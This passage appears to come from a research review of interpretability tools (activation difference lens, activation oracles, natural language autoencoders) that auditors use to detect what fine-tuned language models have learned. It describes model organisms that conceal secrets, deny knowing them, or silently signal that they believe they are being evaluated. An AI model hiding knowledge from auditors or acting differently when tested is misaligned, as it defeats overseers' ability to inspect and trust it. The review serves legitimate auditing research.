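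### Readable words for caution but not for Tokyo

In the copy trained to make safe choices, the ten tokens that best matched the layer-22 vector included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese and Russian, but also the unrelated word "clarinet". The researchers checked the top ten tokens by hand for the risk and safety vectors at layers 20 to 29, and found relevant words at many of these layers. These words were generally rarer at layers where fine-tuning had less effect on the model's self-descriptions.

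The list for the Tokyo vector began with "teger" and included "URI", "engender" and "arrer". Nothing on it suggests Japan or a city. Its match scores were about 0.06 to 0.07, compared with 0.07 to 0.08 for the safety vector, so the scores alone barely distinguish a meaningful list from a meaningless one. If they are cosine similarities, as the paper's description suggests, chance could produce scores this high. Gemma 3 12B has about 262,000 tokens and vectors of 3,840 numbers, so the best match for a random direction would score roughly 0.07. The safety list is convincing because so many of its words have related meanings.

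A vector that the logit lens cannot read may still carry information. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which researchers extract from a model's activations on worked examples of a task and then add to its activations to steer its behaviour. In six models from three families, steering worked even when the logit lens could not find the right answer at any intermediate layer. The vectors worked best in layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable only in layers 28 to 32. Depth may explain part of Wang's result, since the best layer was 2 for the function and 15 for Tokyo, but 22 for the risk task.

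Cheng and colleagues analysed how attention heads transform steering vectors for refusal, and found readable concepts in the result even when the vector itself was unreadable. The same analysis might reveal a city such as Tokyo, but no published study appears to have tried it, or any newer reading tool, on Wang's hidden cities and functions.

The evidence on newer tools comes from other kinds of fine-tuned models, and some of it supports stronger claims than the rest. In the City 50337 example, an auditor might learn from activations that fine-tuning changed the model, that the change concerns cities and distances, or the latent fact itself, which is that City 50337 is Paris.

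### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject can leave a readable trace even when the model processes unrelated text. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, has four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, and record the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each sample.
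2. Average the activation difference at each position j, which gives δⱼ = mean(hⱼ,fine-tuned − hⱼ,original).
3. Turn δⱼ into words, using the logit lens and a method called Patchscope.
4. Add a multiple of δⱼ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers ordinary prompts, as large as possible without making the text incoherent.

The averaging largely cancels differences that depend on the particular text and keeps what fine-tuning adds to every text. Patchscope uses a prompt that lists a few words, each repeated after an arrow, then puts the vector where the next word would go. If the model continues the pattern, it outputs a word for what the vector represents. Patchscope worked better than the logit lens. At the best position for each model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data.

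One model acquired a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. The top ten tokens from its activation difference on unrelated text included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added this difference to the activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the reply began with a "cozy cat coffee".

The researchers tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six had learned a game of hinting at a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. GPT-5, acting as the auditor, had to work out what each model had learned. It received either the results of the Activation Difference Lens or only ordinary answers from the models, and could then send its own prompts to the original and fine-tuned versions of each model.

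| What the auditor had | Found the broad aim | Gave a detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation Difference Lens, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Answers only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The method was much better at finding the subject than the facts. The auditor got credit for identifying the broad aim of the model with false beliefs about baking if it named cake baking as the subject. A higher grade required specific facts, such as the 450°F oven temperature. In one run on a small Gemma model, the auditor described training in technical culinary instruction and scored 3 out of 5, below the 4 needed to count as a detailed description.

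The method works without the model's exact predecessor. When the researchers instead subtracted the activations of a version from before chat training, the difference also included the effects of that training. The auditor still did about as well, presumably because the narrow training came last and left the stronger trace.

### The effect of mixed training data

The trace may be so readable because the training data are unusually narrow. If every document is about cake, the model can lower its error by making cake more likely in every context, without learning when the subject is relevant. Minder and colleagues tested this by removing the trace while the model ran. With u as the unit vector in the direction of δ, they replaced each activation with

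h̃ = h_fine-tuned − [(h_fine-tuned − h_original) · u] u.

This restores the original model's value along u and leaves everything else as it was after fine-tuning. All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of them, Qwen3 1.7B and a small Llama 3.2, became better at predicting ordinary web text, as expected if the trace is a form of overfitting. Gemma 3 1B did not improve on web text, perhaps because fine-tuning had changed its activations more generally.

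Unrelated training documents should discourage such a constant shift. Suppose that it lowers the error by a on each of N cake documents and raises it by b on each of M unrelated ones. Training then favours the shift only when

N · a > M · b.

As M grows, the model does better if its activations represent cake only when cake is relevant to the text. Consistent with this, the trace became much weaker when the researchers added just 4,000 web documents to 40,000 synthetic ones. With equal numbers of each, the auditor's average score was at most 2 out of 5 in every setting.

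In some models, the added web text also weakened the false facts. The trace disappeared fastest in Llama 3.2 1B, which also learned the facts less well. But a model with a weak trace may still have learned something. Slocum and colleagues trained a much larger Llama model on equal numbers of synthetic and web documents, and it still applied most of its false facts in practical tasks.

The researchers found little or no trace of broad chat training. More realistic training on a specialised subject left a weaker but still partly detectable trace. The 91% therefore comes from favourable cases, and an auditor should not expect the same from a commercial model with varied training data.

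The city task suits the method in one respect, because every training document concerns cities and the method would probably reveal that subject. In Wang's experiment with a single hidden city, the LoRA addition also produced vectors along the Tokyo direction on an unrelated naval passage. Patchscope or steering might read that direction where the logit lens failed. Five hidden cities would be harder to identify, because an average over unrelated text might contain a mixture of all five or none of them.

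### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. Each oracle was a copy of the original model with its own LoRA addition. It learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about an assistant's hidden instructions, such as what tone they required, with activations from the conversation;
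- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review was positive;
- requests to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the tokens whose activations it received.

The oracle's training included no activations from fine-tuned models, so any success on such a model would show that the oracle could apply its skill to something new.

To give an oracle an activation, the researchers put a placeholder token in its prompt. After the oracle's second layer, they changed the placeholder's activation h to

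h′ = h + |h| · v/|v|,

where v is the activation under study. The formula scales v to the same length as h, so activations from different sources all enter at a similar strength. It also discards the length of v. An oracle that receives an activation difference cannot tell from the result whether fine-tuning changed the model a lot or a little.

The researchers then tested whether an oracle could recover facts that were missing from the model's input. They fine-tuned models on invented biographies and interviews of 100 people that included details such as each person's favourite food and board game. They then gave a fine-tuned model the words "My name is" followed by one of the names, and asked the oracle about that person. The oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku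 3.5 answered 35% correctly.

The biographies stated these facts, so they were not latent. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people, so asking them directly worked far better than reading their activations. But they did no better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts, which suggests that they had learned the facts in a fragile form. A prompt that contains only a name also does little to make a model retrieve that person's favourite food. The fact may stay in the weights and not enter the activations until someone asks about it.

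Karvonen and colleagues also tested oracles on activation differences from six models they had trained to give bad advice about money, medicine or sport. Half of the training data was ordinary chat. An auditor with the oracle scored an average of 2 out of 5, which meant it usually found the subject, such as risky finance. The Activation Difference Lens did equally well, and output-only methods did slightly worse. So mixing in this much chat did not remove the subject from these models' activations.

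### Models that keep a secret

The closest test on a latent fact uses a model that has inferred its user's gender. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions that users asked about themselves, on subjects such as health and lifestyle. The answers all suited a woman in one version of the data and a man in another. The data never stated the user's gender and included replies in which the assistant denied knowing it. The fine-tuned models could use the gender to answer new questions that depended on it.

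This inference is easier than locating City 50337. A single answer about health can reveal a user's gender, so the model mainly has to learn that the same gender applies to every user.

The researchers also made two other kinds of secret-keeping model. One kind gives hints about a secret word in the game Taboo but never says it. The training data do not contain the word, so the model has to infer it. The other kind, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follows an encoded instruction without revealing it, but this secret comes from the prompt rather than from training.

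For an earlier draft, the researchers trained the gender and Taboo models without unrelated data, which made activation-reading tools unrealistically effective on Taboo. They therefore retrained these models with ten ordinary conversations for every example about the secret.

A small language model then guessed each secret. For the gender models, it chose between two genders, so random guessing would be right half the time. The best methods used only the secret-keeping model's outputs. One method wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. Another had the model write the user's next message, since it had learned to keep the secret only when speaking as the assistant. These methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on gender and on encoded instructions.

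Tools that read activations also helped the auditor, but less. The logit lens could bring up words for the right gender while the model denied knowing it, though a related method sometimes gave words for both genders. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may not represent the secret then. The tools were more useful on ordinary prompts, where the model needed the secret to write a good answer. Similar readings from the original model generally did not help, so the useful information came from fine-tuning.

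Karvonen and colleagues later tried activation oracles on the same secrets. On Taboo, the oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation-reading tool. On encoded instructions, it scored 59%, above the earlier tool's 52% but far below the output-only methods. On gender, it did at least as well as the output-only methods. Accuracy also depended on the training settings. An oracle trained only on questions about hidden instructions reached 91% on gender with the best learning rate, but 65% with the next best.

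The output-only methods succeeded partly because the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. The automated output comparisons in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* were run without this hint and did not detect that a model assumed its user was female. A commercial service also may not let an auditor write the start of a reply. When an auditor can do this and knows the kind of secret, reading activations may add little.

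### Whether an oracle reads more than nearby text

An oracle can give a correct answer using only information that the text already shows. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) calls one version of this problem text inversion. More than half of an oracle's training examples train it to recover words near an activation. If it describes a model as uncertain about modular arithmetic, it may only have recovered the words "modular arithmetic" from the preceding text.

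One test of this used logic and maths problems that were either complete or missing a key fact. The model was made to write exactly the same words in both cases, and the oracle received the activations from those words. The words contained no clue about whether the problem was complete, but the model's state should have differed. In 53 of 54 cases the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions, and it never correctly identified the missing fact.

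In another test, the model was about to answer an arithmetic problem without writing out any steps. When asked what number was coming, the oracle gave "10" for every problem shown, including ones whose answers were 138 and −8,369. The right number may still have been among the oracle's less likely answers, but the researchers did not check those.

The oracle is itself a language model, so it can also answer from its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues asked oracles about facts that Chinese models are reluctant to discuss. The oracles did at least as well without activations as with them. They already knew the facts, and their training seems to have made them more willing to answer. The same problem could arise with a hidden city, because an oracle that detects only "a famous European capital" might guess Paris. A fair test would need several hidden cities, including obscure ones.

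Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, defended the method and improved it. They trained oracles on questions hard to answer from the nearby text, and gave them activations from five layers at once. These and other changes raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.44 on a benchmark where 0 is chance. The new oracles gave fewer vague answers and invented fewer details, though they still invented them often.

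They also argued that some of the poor results came from how researchers scored the answers. The original oracles tended to answer "No" whatever the question. In a test of whether a model was deferring to the user's opinion, an oracle's yes-or-no answers were right only half the time. But it usually gave "Yes" a higher probability when the correct answer was yes, and its AUC was 0.83. Here, AUC is the probability that a random question whose answer is yes gets a higher score than a random one whose answer is no, so 0.5 is chance. Jakkli and colleagues had reported AUCs of only about 0.55 to 0.60 on a similar task. If they also calculated these from the oracle's probabilities, a bias towards "No" cannot explain the difference.

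Sampling the oracle several times can catch some invented answers. On Taboo, Bauer's oracle gave the secret word 46.6% of the time. When the researchers accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases had an accepted answer. The filter therefore produced the right word in about 18% of all cases (0.943 × 0.194). Agreement can expose random errors, but not errors the oracle repeats consistently, such as outputting "10" every time.

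### Blind spots for particular concepts

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle worked worse after training on activations from the model under investigation. They made Taboo versions of Qwen3-8B with five secret words, including "leaf" and "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each version's activations, using the same training questions for every oracle.

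On versions that gave hints freely and had no ordinary chat in their training data, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret word 35%. Every oracle did worse on versions trained to refuse requests for the word, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

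An oracle's blind spot for a concept carried over to a different model. The researchers made another model that hid both "leaf" and "moon". On this model, the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability but could often name "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

The information had still reached the oracle, since a simple classifier could identify the secret word from the oracle's own activations when the oracle failed to name it. Removing the LoRA addition from the oracle's layers 18 to 23 made the word more likely in its answers again, so training had apparently changed how the oracle put what it represented into words. Plausibly, the oracle learned to ignore the secret because it was present in the training activations whatever the right answer was.

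This is a problem for anyone who lacks the original model, because they would have to train the oracle on the suspect model itself, and that training could make the oracle miss what they were looking for. Bersia and Gaintseva studied only one base model and a few words, so it is unclear whether the same would happen with a subtler fact.

### An unspoken belief about being tested

A fixed secret may leave much the same trace on every prompt, but a belief about the current conversation, such as whether it is a test, changes from prompt to prompt. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) built a model whose answers show whether it believes it is being tested, to anyone who knows what to look for.

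Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that add the symbol § to their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training stopped the model from mentioning evaluations or the symbol in its reasoning. The model then used the symbol on 99.7% of test-like questions from the MMLU benchmark, but almost never when an instruction stated that the conversation was not an evaluation. Its behavior matched the documents imperfectly, because it reacted more to the format of a test question than to suspicious requests.

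The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from activations that came before it. They tested simple classifiers, activation oracles and the Jacobian lens, which estimates an activation's average effect on the final layer and then converts that effect into tokens. They built every tool from the original model, so none had learned what the symbol meant. Across four sets of prompts, the median AUC was 0.66 for the best classifier, 0.72 for the best version of the Jacobian lens and 0.63 for the best oracle. These modest figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best of many versions using the same prompts. On one set, all three tools performed close to chance.

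Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had more encouraging results with a different tool. They trained one language model, V, to describe an activation h in words, and another, R, to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training reduced

|h − R(V(h))|²,

so a description was good if it contained enough information to rebuild the activation. Nobody had to supply correct answers about what the activation meant. The finished versions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

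Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used this tool on it. The tool's descriptions sometimes indicated that the model believed it was in a test when it had not said so. This happened more often in evaluations than in real conversations, and less often when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. One would expect this pattern if the tool detects the belief, but the researchers had no independent record of what the model believed. Donnelly's model provides such a record, but the tests on that model did not include this tool.

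The tool also helped researchers trace an unwanted habit to training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations suggested the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The model had apparently learned the habit from these examples.

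### Change, subject and exact fact

An auditor with both versions of a model can compare their weights to show that fine-tuning changed it. Activations are more useful for detecting a change that has not yet affected the text. When Jakkli and colleagues steered a model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, an oracle detected the change before a language model reading the output could. This is encouraging for finding latent facts that work like steering vectors. But Karvonen and colleagues mention pirate talk as an example of the personas in the oracles' training data, so it may have been unusually easy to detect.

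The evidence that activations reveal the subject of training is good for narrow datasets and weaker for mixed ones. Tools that describe activations often get the subject right but the details wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, Fraser-Taliente's descriptions might name a king from that dynasty whom the text never mentioned. In that work, a claim was more likely to be true when it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. An auditor could use these descriptions to decide what to ask the model, then use its answers to check the details.

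The best evidence that the exact fact can be read from activations comes from work on secret words and the user's gender. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a tool that groups activations into regions and keeps the regions that contain only the fine-tuned model's activations. It was tested on 21 Taboo models, which give hints about a secret word. In 17 of them, at least one of these regions had the secret word among its four best-matching tokens, and in 12 it was the best match. An auditor who did not know the word would still have to work out which region to trust. The activations were also taken when the model was about to give a hint, so the secret word was relevant to what it would write next.

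These secrets are simpler than most of the hidden values in Treutlein's tasks. Choosing between two genders takes one bit of information, while picking Paris from 1,000 cities takes about ten. A secret word is also a single token or close to it, so tools that produce lists of tokens can display it easily. No single token can express the function 3x + 2 or a coin's 70% chance of landing heads. An oracle could describe such a value in a sentence, but nobody appears to have tested whether it can do so when a model has inferred the value from scattered observations.

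### Facts that the model has not yet joined

Some conclusions may not exist in the activations until the model combines two facts. Balesni's models learned from separate documents that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing, but they could combine these facts only by writing out the steps. No study appears to have tested directly whether a tool can read "Showing" from the activations before the model combines the facts.

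Existing evidence suggests that reading an inferred fact from activations would usually fail. Without written steps, Balesni's open models did not favour the right city at all. An activation might still contain a trace of the city that never affects the output, but there is no obvious reason training would have put it there. An oracle made from the original model could not supply the city either, even if it read "Hay" from an activation, because it was never trained on the fine-tuning data that included Hay's birthplace.

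When a conclusion depends on common knowledge, an oracle may supply it without reading it from the fine-tuned model's activations. For example, an oracle that read "Paris" from the activations for City 50337 could name boeuf bourguignon as a local dish by itself, so its answer would not show whether the fine-tuned model had connected the city with the dish.

The bridge entity, which links the steps of an inference, is often easier to read from activations than the conclusion. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a case in vision-language models, which process images as well as text. The bridge entity, a state or country, was readable both at the city's name and at the end of the prompt. Replacing it at the city's name changed the answer more often, so a concept can be readable where the model uses it less. In the small network that Zhang and colleagues trained, the lower layers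 consistently represented the bridge entity even for facts that the network could not combine. An auditor who read the bridge entity in such a network might wrongly conclude that the network could reach the conclusion.

The answer could be readable earlier if training had already linked Russ directly to Showing, which may have happened when both facts appeared in the same document. Researchers could test this by training one model on the two facts in separate documents and another on both facts together. They could then look for "Showing" in each model's activations when the prompt mentions only Russ, when it asks the full question, and after the model has written "Hay".
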